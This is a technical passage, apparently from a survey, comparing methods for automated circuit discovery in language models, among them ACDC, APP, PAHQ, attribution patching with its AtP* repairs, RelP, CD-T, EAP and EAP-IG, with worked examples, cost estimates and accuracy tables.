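Kramár and colleagues recommend Blocks for a single prompt pair and random subsets for many pairs, since each random subset can use a different pair. They also describe a way to use fewer runs over many pairs while still patching one node at a time. With $D$ pairs, the researcher tests all $N$ nodes on one pair, then only the top $N/D$ on the rest. This takes fewer than $2N$ runs, compared with $ND$ for the full set. For 120 pairs that is about 60 times fewer, but the number of runs still grows with the number of nodes, and the method can miss a node that matters on only a few prompts. In their comparison, gradient estimates found the important nodes with less computation than any of these methods.

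### Greedy pruning with ACDC

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) in 2023 to automate the search for edges. It starts with the whole graph and removes what it can:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and record the full model's output on the clean prompts.
2. Start at the output and work backwards through the nodes, so that each node comes after everything it feeds into.
3. At the current node, take one incoming edge, replace the value it carries with the counterfactual value, and run the model.
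4. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's, usually with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the patch increases the divergence by less than $\tau$, leave the edge patched for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for every edge. The edges that remain unpatched form the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues reported that, on the task of completing a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and that earlier manual work had found all 68. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran ACDC on the indirect-object task with 21 thresholds between 0.001 and 3.16. ACDC scored 0.98 at separating the known circuit's edges from all others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

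That score summarises all 21 thresholds, but someone studying a new behaviour has to choose one without knowing the right answer. The threshold also applies to each removal separately, so small increases in divergence can add up. A hundred removals that each increase it by 0.009 would all stay below a threshold of 0.01 but increase it by 0.9 in total.

The order of the tests also affects which heads ACDC keeps. If heads A and B can each compensate for the other's loss, patching A first changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Patching B then breaks the behaviour, so ACDC keeps B. Had it tested B first, it would have kept A instead. ACDC still does better than a sweep of single heads, which would find neither, but its circuit makes one of two interchangeable heads look essential and the other irrelevant.

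Run times vary with the hardware, the threshold and the number of prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues measured a little over five hours for GPT-2 small on this task, while Wang, Yang and colleagues measured 99 minutes with a threshold of 0.001. Greedy removal alone can test every edge, so the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of heads. A search can skip the tests for any node that has lost all its outgoing edges, because that node can no longer affect the output. If few nodes survive, the number of tests then grows roughly in proportion to the number of heads.

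### Pruning before path patching

Engineers prune models to make them smaller and faster, and many pruning methods need only a few runs. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tried using FLAP, one of these methods, to find circuits directly. FLAP scores each head by the size of its weights and activations. It produced much larger circuits than path patching did, and it often discarded heads that respond only to a particular pattern in the text, such as induction heads.

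They therefore designed a second score, Contrastive FLAP, which uses the difference between the clean and counterfactual prompts:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{cf}} \rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is a weight and $X$ contains the activations that it multiplies. A head that behaves the same on both prompts scores close to zero. This filters out many irrelevant heads, but it can also remove a previous-token head that the circuit needs. Accelerated Path Patching (APP) therefore keeps every head that either score selects and runs automated path patching only on those heads.

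Andersen and colleagues tested APP on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using five tasks for each model. They state in the abstract that pruning removes 56% of heads on average, but in their detailed results 56% is the minimum and the average is about 65%. They report that APP reduces the computation needed for path patching by between 59.63% and 93.27%. This reduction can exceed the share of heads removed because path patching tests pairs of heads. Pruning leaves fewer senders to test for each receiver, and often fewer receivers too.

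This still reduces the number of exact tests only by a constant factor. The procedure requires each score to discard at least 60% of the heads at any model size, and the scores together removed about the same share in GPT-2 small (66%) as in Qwen2.5-7B (64%), which has more than five times as many heads.

For the indirect-object task, the circuits compare as follows. The faithfulness test gives all heads outside the circuit their counterfactual values.

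| Model | Heads, path patching | Heads, APP | Path-patching heads that APP also found | Faithfulness, path patching → APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21 | 19 | 86% | 97% → 82% |
| GPT-2 large | 193 | 92 | 48% | 93% → 68% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62 | 36 | 56% | 76% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 121 | 137 | 74% | 61% → 62% |

Across all tasks and models, APP found about 64% of the heads that path patching found, and average faithfulness fell from 76% to 70%. Some of the loss happens during pruning, before path patching begins. In GPT-2 large, pruning kept only 53% of the heads in the indirect-object circuit, and no later step could recover the others.

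A low overlap doesn't always mean a worse circuit. On a task about gendered pronouns, APP found only 48% of the path-patching heads in Qwen2.5-7B, yet its circuit had a faithfulness of 77%, compared with 69% for the path-patching circuit. The reference circuits also come from an automated search with adjustable thresholds. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Andersen and colleagues also searched manually and found 15 heads, 14 of which were among the 21 found by the automated search.

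The path-patching circuits also suggest that group testing, which saves the most tests when few heads matter, may help less in larger models. GPT-2 large has five times as many heads as GPT-2 small, but its indirect-object circuit contains nine times as many. Some of that difference may come from the search settings, which Andersen and colleagues say were not ideal for GPT-2 large.

### Making each test cheaper

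Software can skip the parts of a run that a patch leaves unchanged, which cuts the work to about a quarter on average. It saves the residual stream at each layer to restart from the patched layer. It also saves the keys and values of earlier token positions to recompute only the patched position and those after it. The saving is much larger for heads at the final position, since only one token needs recomputing. For Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, at 16 bits per number, the saved data would take about 4 GB, compared with 140 GB for the weights. Both techniques reduce the work of a full sweep by a constant factor.

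Batching runs several copies of the same prompt side by side, each with a different head patched. The number of operations stays the same, but the GPU reads each weight once for the whole batch and spends less time idle. This helps most with small models and short prompts. Wang, Yang and colleagues could fit batches of six for GPT-2 medium but only four for GPT-2 XL, so this constant-factor saving may shrink for larger models, where each test takes more compute.

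Lower numerical precision also makes runs faster, but reducing it everywhere makes the search fail. When Wang, Yang and colleagues stored everything in 8 bits, ACDC's score for recovering the indirect-object circuit fell from 0.98 to 0.53, close to chance. Patching one edge often changes the residual stream only slightly, and 8-bit numbers are too coarse to record the change. In the format they used, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 1 apart, so adding 0.3 to 9 gives 9.

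PAHQ (Per Attention Head Quantization) keeps 32-bit precision for the head whose outgoing edge is being tested, and uses 8 bits for the other heads and 16 for the rest of the model. ACDC tests edges one at a time in a known order, so the software can copy the next head's 32-bit weights to the GPU while the current calculation is still running. On GPT-2 small, PAHQ cut the search time from 99 minutes to 21 and memory use from 6.2 GB to 4.2 GB. Most of the speedup depends on running the copying and calculations in parallel. Without background copying, the mixed-precision search took 72 minutes, and it took 94 when the high- and low-precision calculations also ran one after the other.

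PAHQ's recovery score was 0.96, close to ordinary ACDC's 0.98, but the faithfulness of the circuit fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Wang, Yang and colleagues also ran PAHQ on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, but they had no exact result to compare it with because ordinary ACDC required too much computation at that size. Their baseline stores the whole model in 32 bits. Researchers usually run large models in 16 bits already, so they should expect a smaller saving from PAHQ.

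PAHQ makes each test faster but doesn't reduce the number of tests, and Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't solve the problem for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Even if researchers could combine its fivefold speed-up with the fourfold saving from reusing earlier layers and positions, each sweep would be 20 times faster, which is small compared with the 21,000-fold difference between GPT-2 small and Chinchilla.

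## Estimating every head's effect in a few passes

Exact patching needs a separate run for every node because each patch can change everything the model computes after it. Attribution patching (AtP) uses gradients to estimate what the result of each run would be. It takes three passes through the model per prompt pair, regardless of how many heads the model has.

### Deriving the estimate

Take one node $n$, such as the output of a head at one token position. Let $f(a)$ be the metric when the model runs on the clean prompt with the value $a$ inserted at that node and all later layers recomputed. Exact patching measures $f(n(x_{\text{cf}})) - f(n(x_{\text{clean}}))$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces $f$ with its tangent at the clean value:

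$$f(a) \approx f(n(x_{\text{clean}})) + \big(a - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

Setting $a$ to the counterfactual value and subtracting the clean metric leaves the estimate:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{cf}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

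The estimated effect of patching a node is the change in the node's value multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to that value. Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the counterfactual, and the gradient is (1, −0.4). The estimated effect of patching the head is $-1.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = -1.7$.

Four steps give the estimate for every node:

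1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the value of every node.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, save the same values and calculate the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric. Backpropagation works from the output towards the input, and on the way it produces the gradient with respect to every intermediate value.
4. For each node, subtract the clean value from the counterfactual one and take the dot product with the gradient.

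Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the researcher keeps the gradients of the activations. The dot products take very little compute. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. It also needs more memory, because the backward pass uses values saved from the forward pass.

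Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method for language models, after he had worked on it at Anthropic. He estimated that for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, it would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt. He added that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then test positions separately only for the important heads. For Chinchilla's 21 million attention nodes on a 1,024-token prompt, the same calculation gives 1.4 seconds instead of 87 days.

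Kramár and colleagues trace the expansion to earlier work on pruning by Figurnov and colleagues in 2016 and Molchanov and colleagues in 2017, and note that Michel and colleagues used something similar in 2019.

Because the estimates are linear, the estimate for an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' estimates, and a head's estimate across all positions is the sum of its estimates at each position. Estimates for heads in different layers can't be added this way, because the earlier head's estimate already includes its effect through the later one. The method also can't detect interactions, because each gradient describes the effect of changing one node while the others respond as they would to a very small change.

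Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. He could recover the broad outline of the known circuit from the estimates. A linear estimate is most accurate for small changes, and replacing one head's output is usually a much smaller change than replacing the whole residual stream.

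He therefore recommended using the method to generate hypotheses that exact patching can then test. Kramár and colleagues use it the same way, ranking all nodes by their estimated effect and patching them exactly from the top down. They mainly want to find out when an important node gets an estimate near zero, since the search may then never reach it.

### Saturated attention

The tangent is a poor guide when a head attends almost entirely to one token. If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid,

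$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where $s$ measures how far the token's score exceeds the combined scores of the others. Suppose that $s$ is 8 on the clean prompt and that patching the key lowers it to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope of the sigmoid at 8 is only 0.000335, so the gradient estimate is $-10 \times 0.000335$, or about −0.003. The patch removes nearly all of the head's attention to the token, but the estimate is 260 times too small.

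The direction of patching matters here. If the researcher starts from the counterfactual run and inserts the clean key, the slope at −2 is 0.105 and the estimated change is +1.05. This is higher than the true change of +0.88, but large enough that the researcher would notice the effect.

Kramár and colleagues found the same thing in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They ranked its attention nodes by true effect and by estimated effect. Many of the important nodes with low estimates were queries and keys that changed the attention pattern a lot when patched.

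Their repair computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the software combines the counterfactual query with the clean keys, which gives a new set of attention weights. The estimate becomes

$$\hat{I}_Q(n) = \big(\text{attn}_{\text{patched}} - \text{attn}_{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \text{attn}}$$

In the example above, suppose that, according to the gradient, moving all of the head's attention away from the token would lower the logit difference by 3. The repaired estimate is then $-0.88 \times 3 = -2.6$, while the original estimate would be −0.01.

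Keys take more work because every later position reads them. The software has to add up the effects on all the queries that can attend to the patched key, and doing this naively takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues found a shortcut. Changing the score of token $t$ leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to each other, so the new pattern follows from one number:

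$$\Delta\text{attn} = \frac{\Delta\text{attn}_t}{1 - \text{attn}_t}\,\big(e_t - \text{attn}_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here $e_t$ is a vector with 1 at position $t$ and 0 elsewhere. With this formula, the time grows only with the square of the prompt length, as in ordinary attention. Repairing all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

MLPs have a similar non-linearity. Kramár and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating a neuron's value *after* its activation function as the node. This doesn't change the result of exact patching, but the estimate no longer has to approximate the activation function itself.

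### Effects that nearly cancel

An important node can also get a low estimate when its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. Suppose that patching a head changes the logit difference by −3.0 directly and that later heads add 2.7 back, for a true total of −0.3. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $-3.0 + 2.97 = -0.03$, a tenth of the true effect.

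The repair, GradDrop, runs the backward pass again once for each layer. Each time it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, as if that layer did not respond to the patch. Any cancellation that depends on that layer then disappears. The final score for a node averages the absolute values of these estimates over the model's $L$ layers:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_{\text{AtP},\,\ell\text{ dropped}}(n)\big|$$

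The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the node's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model where one later layer does all the compensating, dropping that layer gives 3.0 and dropping any of the ten others gives 0.03. The score is $(3.0 + 10 \times 0.03)/11 = 0.3$. It matches the true effect exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but it is now ten times higher, which moves the head up the ranking. The benefit is smaller in deeper models because the average includes more layers that make no difference. With 80 layers, the same head would score 0.07.

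To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose rankings GradDrop corrected most. Two fit the explanation well, with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between several indirect routes.

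AtP\* is the name for attribution patching with both repairs. These are approximate costs for one 1,024-token prompt pair on Chinchilla, at the GPU speed assumed for the exact sweep:

| Procedure | Cost in forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AtP | 4 | 1.4 seconds |
| AtP with the softmax recomputed | under 6 | about 2 seconds |
| AtP\* (with GradDrop as well) | under 166 | about 1 minute |
| Exact patching of every attention node | 21 million | 87 days |

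GradDrop accounts for almost all of the compute AtP\* uses, and that compute grows with the number of layers. Reusing intermediate results between the backward passes cuts it roughly in half.

### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on four Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. One set of experiments used attention nodes and the other used MLP neurons, with each token position counted separately. The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token. They also patched every node exactly to find out which ones really mattered.

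The experiments used three single prompt pairs and two larger sets. The first pair used an indirect-object sentence about Michael and Jessica. The second required the model to name the country of a city, which was Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the counterfactual. The third consisted of two unrelated passages of ordinary text. The larger sets contained 120 indirect-object pairs and 100 pairs that required the model to choose between "a" and "an".

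They scored each method by its cost of verified recall, the number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then patch nodes in the estimated order until the $K$ most important ones have all been found. If a method uses four passes for its estimates and ranks the last of the ten most important nodes 50th, it needs 54 passes for $K = 10$. The minimum is 10, for a perfect ranking that takes no passes to compute.

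AtP did better than testing nodes in random order or patching random subsets, blocks or hierarchies of blocks. Kramár and colleagues tuned the group methods to use the least compute, which favored those methods because AtP has nothing to tune. AtP\* improved on AtP for single prompt pairs by finding important nodes that AtP had ranked very low. Recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention nodes on the city prompt.

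Even AtP\* ranked a few important nodes far down the list, so finding all of them took a lot of compute. When Kramár and colleagues tried to find only 90% of the important nodes, they needed considerably less. The methods did only slightly worse on the unrelated passages, which suggests that they don't depend on a neat circuit or a carefully matched counterfactual.

GradDrop isn't always worth the extra compute. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so GradDrop adds the equivalent of about 72 forward passes per prompt pair, enough to patch about 72 more nodes exactly. The extra passes don't help when a model has no badly underestimated nodes. GradDrop also has less to correct over many prompt pairs, because a node whose effects nearly cancel on one pair usually has a clearer effect on others. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair. For a larger set, they recommend AtP with the softmax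 recomputed but without GradDrop for attention nodes, and plain AtP for neurons.

Averaging over prompt pairs can also cancel out a head's effects. A head that raises the metric by 1 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues found that such sign changes were common, so they took the absolute value of the estimate for each pair before averaging.

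The experiments support using AtP to decide which nodes to patch, but they don't show that its estimates of effect size are accurate, because Kramár and colleagues compared only rankings. Kramár and colleagues also found that AtP\* did noticeably worse on the indirect-object task when they patched clean values into the counterfactual run, and they had no satisfactory explanation. They caution that models much larger than Pythia-12B might behave differently.

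Exact patching underrates heads that have backups, so a method that matches it perfectly will underrate them too. Nanda noticed that AtP sometimes gives these heads large estimates instead. In GPT-2 small, backup heads compensate so non-linearly that AtP's linear approximation at the starting point can miss the compensation. Nanda considered this an advantage of AtP, but a researcher who then patches such a head exactly will see little change and may discard it as a false alarm.

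### Bounding what the estimates missed

After patching the nodes at the top of the list, a researcher still has to decide whether any lower-ranked nodes are important. Kramár and colleagues use a statistical test for this. They set aside the 1,024 nodes with the highest AtP\* scores and patch random subsets of the rest, which gives an estimated effect $d$ for each of them, as in ordinary subset patching.

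The test starts from the assumption that a node has a true effect of at least $\theta$ and asks whether the data rule this out. The statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |d|}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of $d$. The smallest $\theta$ that the test can reject is the upper bound for that node. With made-up numbers, if $d$ is 0.02 and $s$ is 0.01, the 99% bound is about $0.02 + 2.33 \times 0.01 = 0.043$. The largest bound among all the remaining nodes then applies to the whole group. With 99% confidence, no node outside the top 1,024 has an effect above that value.

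The bound doesn't need a correction for testing thousands of nodes at once. Such tests normally need one because some nodes will look unusual by chance, but this bound is wrong only if random error hides the node that really has the largest effect. The chance of that doesn't increase with the number of other nodes.

Setting the top nodes aside makes the test more precise, because a few large effects would otherwise add noise to every subset. After that, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. In one of Kramár and colleagues' examples, on a single prompt pair, the bound settled fairly early near the largest effect that AtP\* had missed. In another, AtP\* had missed no large effect, and the bound kept falling as they added runs.

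Like other subset patching, the test is most efficient on large sets of prompts. Exact patching of 1,024 nodes on each of 120 pairs would take 122,880 runs, far more than the test needs.

The guarantee depends on effects being roughly additive and on their random variation being close to normal. It also covers only the effects of single nodes. When Kramár and colleagues used subset patching as a search method, they included each node in 1% or 3% of subsets. At these rates, two heads that back each other up will seldom be in the same subset, so the bound can be low and still correct even though removing both heads would break the behaviour.

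### Changing the rules of the backward pass

GradDrop repeats the backward pass many times. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) runs it once but changes how the pass treats the non-linear parts of the model. The method, relevance patching, borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's output. It distributes the output backwards among the parts that produced it, using rules meant to keep the total constant from layer to layer.

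The formula is the same as for AtP, with a propagation coefficient $\rho$ in place of the gradient:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{cf}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \rho(n)$$

An ordinary backward pass computes $\rho$ once the software treats certain quantities as constants:

- For normalisation, the number that divides the residual stream is a constant, as in direct logit attribution.
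- An activation function such as GELU multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. The rule treats this factor as a constant.
- Some MLPs multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Treating both as variable would count the product twice, so the rule halves the result.
- Linear layers keep their ordinary gradient.

The rule for activation functions helps with neurons whose input is on a flat part of the curve. For example, the slope of GELU at −0.75 is almost zero. If patching moves a neuron's input from −0.75 to 2, its output rises by 2.12, but the gradient estimate is only about 0.002. The new rule multiplies the change in input by $\Phi(-0.75) = 0.227$ instead of the slope, which gives $2.75 \times 0.227 = 0.62$. This is still less than a third of the true change, but it is much closer than the gradient estimate.

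Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared AtP and RelP with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs. The table gives each method's correlation with exact patching, with AtP first and RelP second. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
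| GPT-2 large | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

RelP is much more accurate than AtP for MLPs and the residual stream. For attention outputs, which matter most for finding heads, AtP was already accurate in six of the eight models and slightly better than RelP in GPT-2 small. The exception is GPT-2 large, where RelP raised the score from 0.461 to 0.965.

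Kramár and colleagues studied a toy model that only normalises its input, and their analysis suggests why the residual stream benefits more. Treating the divisor as a constant is exact when the clean and counterfactual vectors have the same length, and it also helps when they point in very different directions. It usually increases the error when they are close together. Replacing the whole residual stream can change its direction a lot, while replacing one head's output seldom does.

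In Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison, RelP's estimates have a discouraging correlation of 0.569 with the true effects of attention outputs, so they account for only about a third of the variation. One model is not enough to show that accuracy falls with size. The result also doesn't necessarily contradict the better rankings in Pythia-12B, because a few badly overestimated nodes can greatly lower a correlation while adding only a few wasted runs to a search. But estimates from a model of this size are too inaccurate to treat as measurements.

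RelP also doesn't fix the problem of saturated attention. Layer-wise relevance propagation has a rule that treats attention weights as constants, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it. The rule would not help test queries and keys, which affect the output only through the attention weights and would therefore all score zero. RelP's changed rules and the recomputed softmax apply to different parts of the model, so they could in principle be combined. On the indirect-object task, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with plain AtP but not with AtP\*. They also searched for circuits that handle subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using neurons and learned features, not heads. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, a slower method that combines gradients from several points (ten in this test) between the two values.

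RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as AtP. The RelP paper gives no run times in seconds. RelP requires extra work to choose its rules, which depend on the model's design. For example, Qwen2 and Gemma2 needed the halving rule, but the GPT-2 and Pythia models did not.

### Decomposition without gradients

Some metrics have no useful gradient. ACDC usually measures how far the patched model's output is from its own clean output. That distance is zero on the clean run, its lowest possible value, so its gradient there is zero and AtP would give every head a score of zero. Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) avoids gradients altogether. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, adapted it from a method for explaining older kinds of network. It works as follows:

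1. Choose a source head and split its output into a relevant part $\beta$ and an irrelevant part $\gamma$. The irrelevant part is the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, and the relevant part is the difference from that average.
2. Carry both parts forward through every later component, so that at each point they add up to the model's real activation.
3. At the target, which is the model's output in the first round, measure the relevant part. If the target is another head, the score is the size of $\beta$ divided by the size of $\gamma$.
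4. Repeat this for every possible source head and keep those with the highest scores. Remove any head whose absence improves the circuit's performance.
5. Make the heads found in this round the new targets, and search for earlier heads that affect them. Stop when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or no longer improves.

A linear layer acts on the two parts separately, and the method divides the layer's constant term between them in proportion to their sizes. In attention, the relevant part of a score comes only from the relevant parts of the query and key:

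$$\beta_{\text{score}} = \frac{\beta_q \cdot \beta_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{score}} = \frac{(\beta_q + \gamma_q)\cdot(\beta_k + \gamma_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} - \beta_{\text{score}}$$

Hsu and colleagues describe these equations as free of approximation. The two parts always add up exactly, but the relevant part is not the effect of removing the source head. Suppose the query and key are single numbers, with relevant and irrelevant parts of 1 and 2 for the query and 1 and 3 for the key. Ignoring the scaling, the score is $3 \times 4 = 12$. Removing the relevant parts would lower the score to $2 \times 3 = 6$, a fall of 6. CD-T counts only $1 \times 1 = 1$ as relevant, because it assigns all the products of a relevant and an irrelevant part to the irrelevant side.

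Hsu and colleagues tested how well CD-T recovers three circuits that researchers had already found by hand. In GPT-2 small, one circuit performs the indirect-object task and another completes a date range with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model without MLPs, fills in variable names in Python function documentation. On the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, CD-T averaged 0.97. It took seconds on one A100 GPU, while ACDC often took hours and was no more accurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, proposed a gradient method for edges, which Hsu and colleagues also tested on whole heads. It was about as fast as CD-T and slightly less accurate on two of the three tasks.

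CD-T was especially good at finding negative name movers and backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. Its scores between heads measure only the size of a contribution, so a head that works against the right answer can rank as high as one that supports it. However, the scores don't distinguish between the two.

CD-T also reached the full model's performance with fewer heads than the gradient method on all three tasks. At equal size, though, the circuits found by hand performed better than those from either automated method.

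The largest model in these tests was GPT-2 small, and the reported speed may not carry over to much larger ones. Each decomposition takes about as much compute as one forward pass, and every round needs one decomposition for each possible source head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a round takes at most 144 decompositions per prompt, about as much compute as patching each head once. CD-T also scores a head's effect on other heads, in addition to its effect on the output. For Chinchilla, a round would take up to 5,120 decompositions, or about half an hour for a 1,024-token prompt at the speed assumed above. With a separate node for each head at each token position, which Hsu and colleagues needed for their best indirect-object circuit, a round would take about three weeks.

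## Scoring the connections between heads

Attribution patching ranks the heads that matter for a behaviour but doesn't show which heads read from which others. Showing that requires a score for every edge, and Chinchilla has about 39.7 million edges. Researchers therefore either estimate the edges' effects from gradients or train a mask that switches off unneeded edges.

### Edge attribution patching

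Syed and colleagues applied the tangent estimate behind AtP to edges and named the result edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$, the estimated effect is

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \big(z_u(x_{\text{cf}}) - z_u(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

where $z_u$ is the sender's output and $\text{in}_v$ the receiver's input. AtP multiplies the same change by the gradient at the sender's own output, which covers every route from there to the model's answer. The gradient at the receiver's input covers only the routes that go through the receiver.

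EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as AtP. A receiver's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so a small change to it has the same effect whichever component caused it. All the edges into a receiver therefore share one gradient. The software saves one change per sender and one gradient per receiver, then multiplies each change by the gradient of each later receiver.

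For example, suppose a model has two components, A and B, and an output, and every value is a single number. B reads A's output $a$ and returns $a^2/4$, and the metric is the sum of A's and B's outputs. On the clean prompt, A is 4 and B is 4, so the metric is 8. On the counterfactual prompt, A is 2 and B is 1, so the metric is 3. On the clean prompt, the gradient at the output is 1, and the gradient at B's input is the slope of $a^2/4$ at $a = 4$, which is 2.

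| Edge | Change in sender | Gradient at receiver | EAP score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → output | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| B → output | −3 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| A → B | −2 | 2 | −4 | −3 |

The scores for the edges into the output are exact because the output only adds its inputs. The score for A → B is a third too large because B's curve gets flatter as A falls. The scores of A's two outgoing edges add up to −6, which is also AtP's estimate for A as a node, but A's true effect is −5. Adding scores along a single route would count the same influence twice, since A → B and B → output measure it at two points.

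The multiplications take little compute in a small model, but the compute they need grows with the number of edges. For Chinchilla, whose residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, they need about 4.6 times as many operations as a forward pass. EAP on one 1,024-token prompt pair would then take about as much compute as nine forward passes, or about three seconds at the GPU speed assumed earlier. Patching the same edges one at a time would take about 165 days.

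Syed and colleagues averaged the scores over prompt pairs and kept the $k$ edges with the largest absolute values. They tested EAP on three circuits that researchers had found by hand, which Hsu and colleagues later used to test CD-T. EAP separated the edges in the known circuits from the rest better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had absolute scores above 0.25.

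EAP succeeds even though its estimates are inaccurate. In the small model that fills in Python documentation, EAP scores explained 27% of the variation in exact edge effects, and Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The worst errors came from edges with the same kind of curve as A → B in the example. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it keeps, which recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone.

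### Averaging gradients along a path

Like AtP, EAP can miss an important edge when the gradient at the clean prompt is close to zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted integrated gradients, which researchers had already used to find the input words that matter most to a network. Their method, EAP-IG, collects gradients at several points between the counterfactual prompt and the clean one. There is no word halfway between "Mary" and "John", but the software can blend the vectors with which the two words enter the model. With $m$ steps, the score is

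$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = \big(z_u(x_{\text{cf}}) - z_u(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\right|_{x_{\text{cf}} + \frac{k}{m}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{cf}})}$$

In the saturated head from the discussion of AtP, the attention weight falls by 0.88 as the token's lead drops from 8 to −2, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.003. With five steps, the slopes at leads of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 average 0.075, which gives a predicted fall of 0.75. In the three-node example, using five steps changes the score of A → B from −4 to −3.2, much closer to the true value of −3.

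Both calculations assume that the internal value changes evenly as the prompt changes. In a real model, the blended prompt also affects all the earlier layers, so the average is only an estimate of the effect of patching one edge.

Each extra step adds a forward and a backward pass, which together take about as much compute as three forward passes. Hanna and colleagues use five steps and describe the method as five times slower than EAP. Counting passes gives a factor of four, because both methods need only one counterfactual run. Five steps take the equivalent of 16 forward passes, and EAP takes 4. Three steps would have been enough on the three tasks where they varied the number.

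They also tried a version that needs less compute because it averages only the gradients at the two original prompts. EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks. A slower version, from Marks and colleagues, blends the outputs of internal components instead of the input vectors. It has to process the layers one after another, so its running time also grows with the model's depth. Its circuits were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG.

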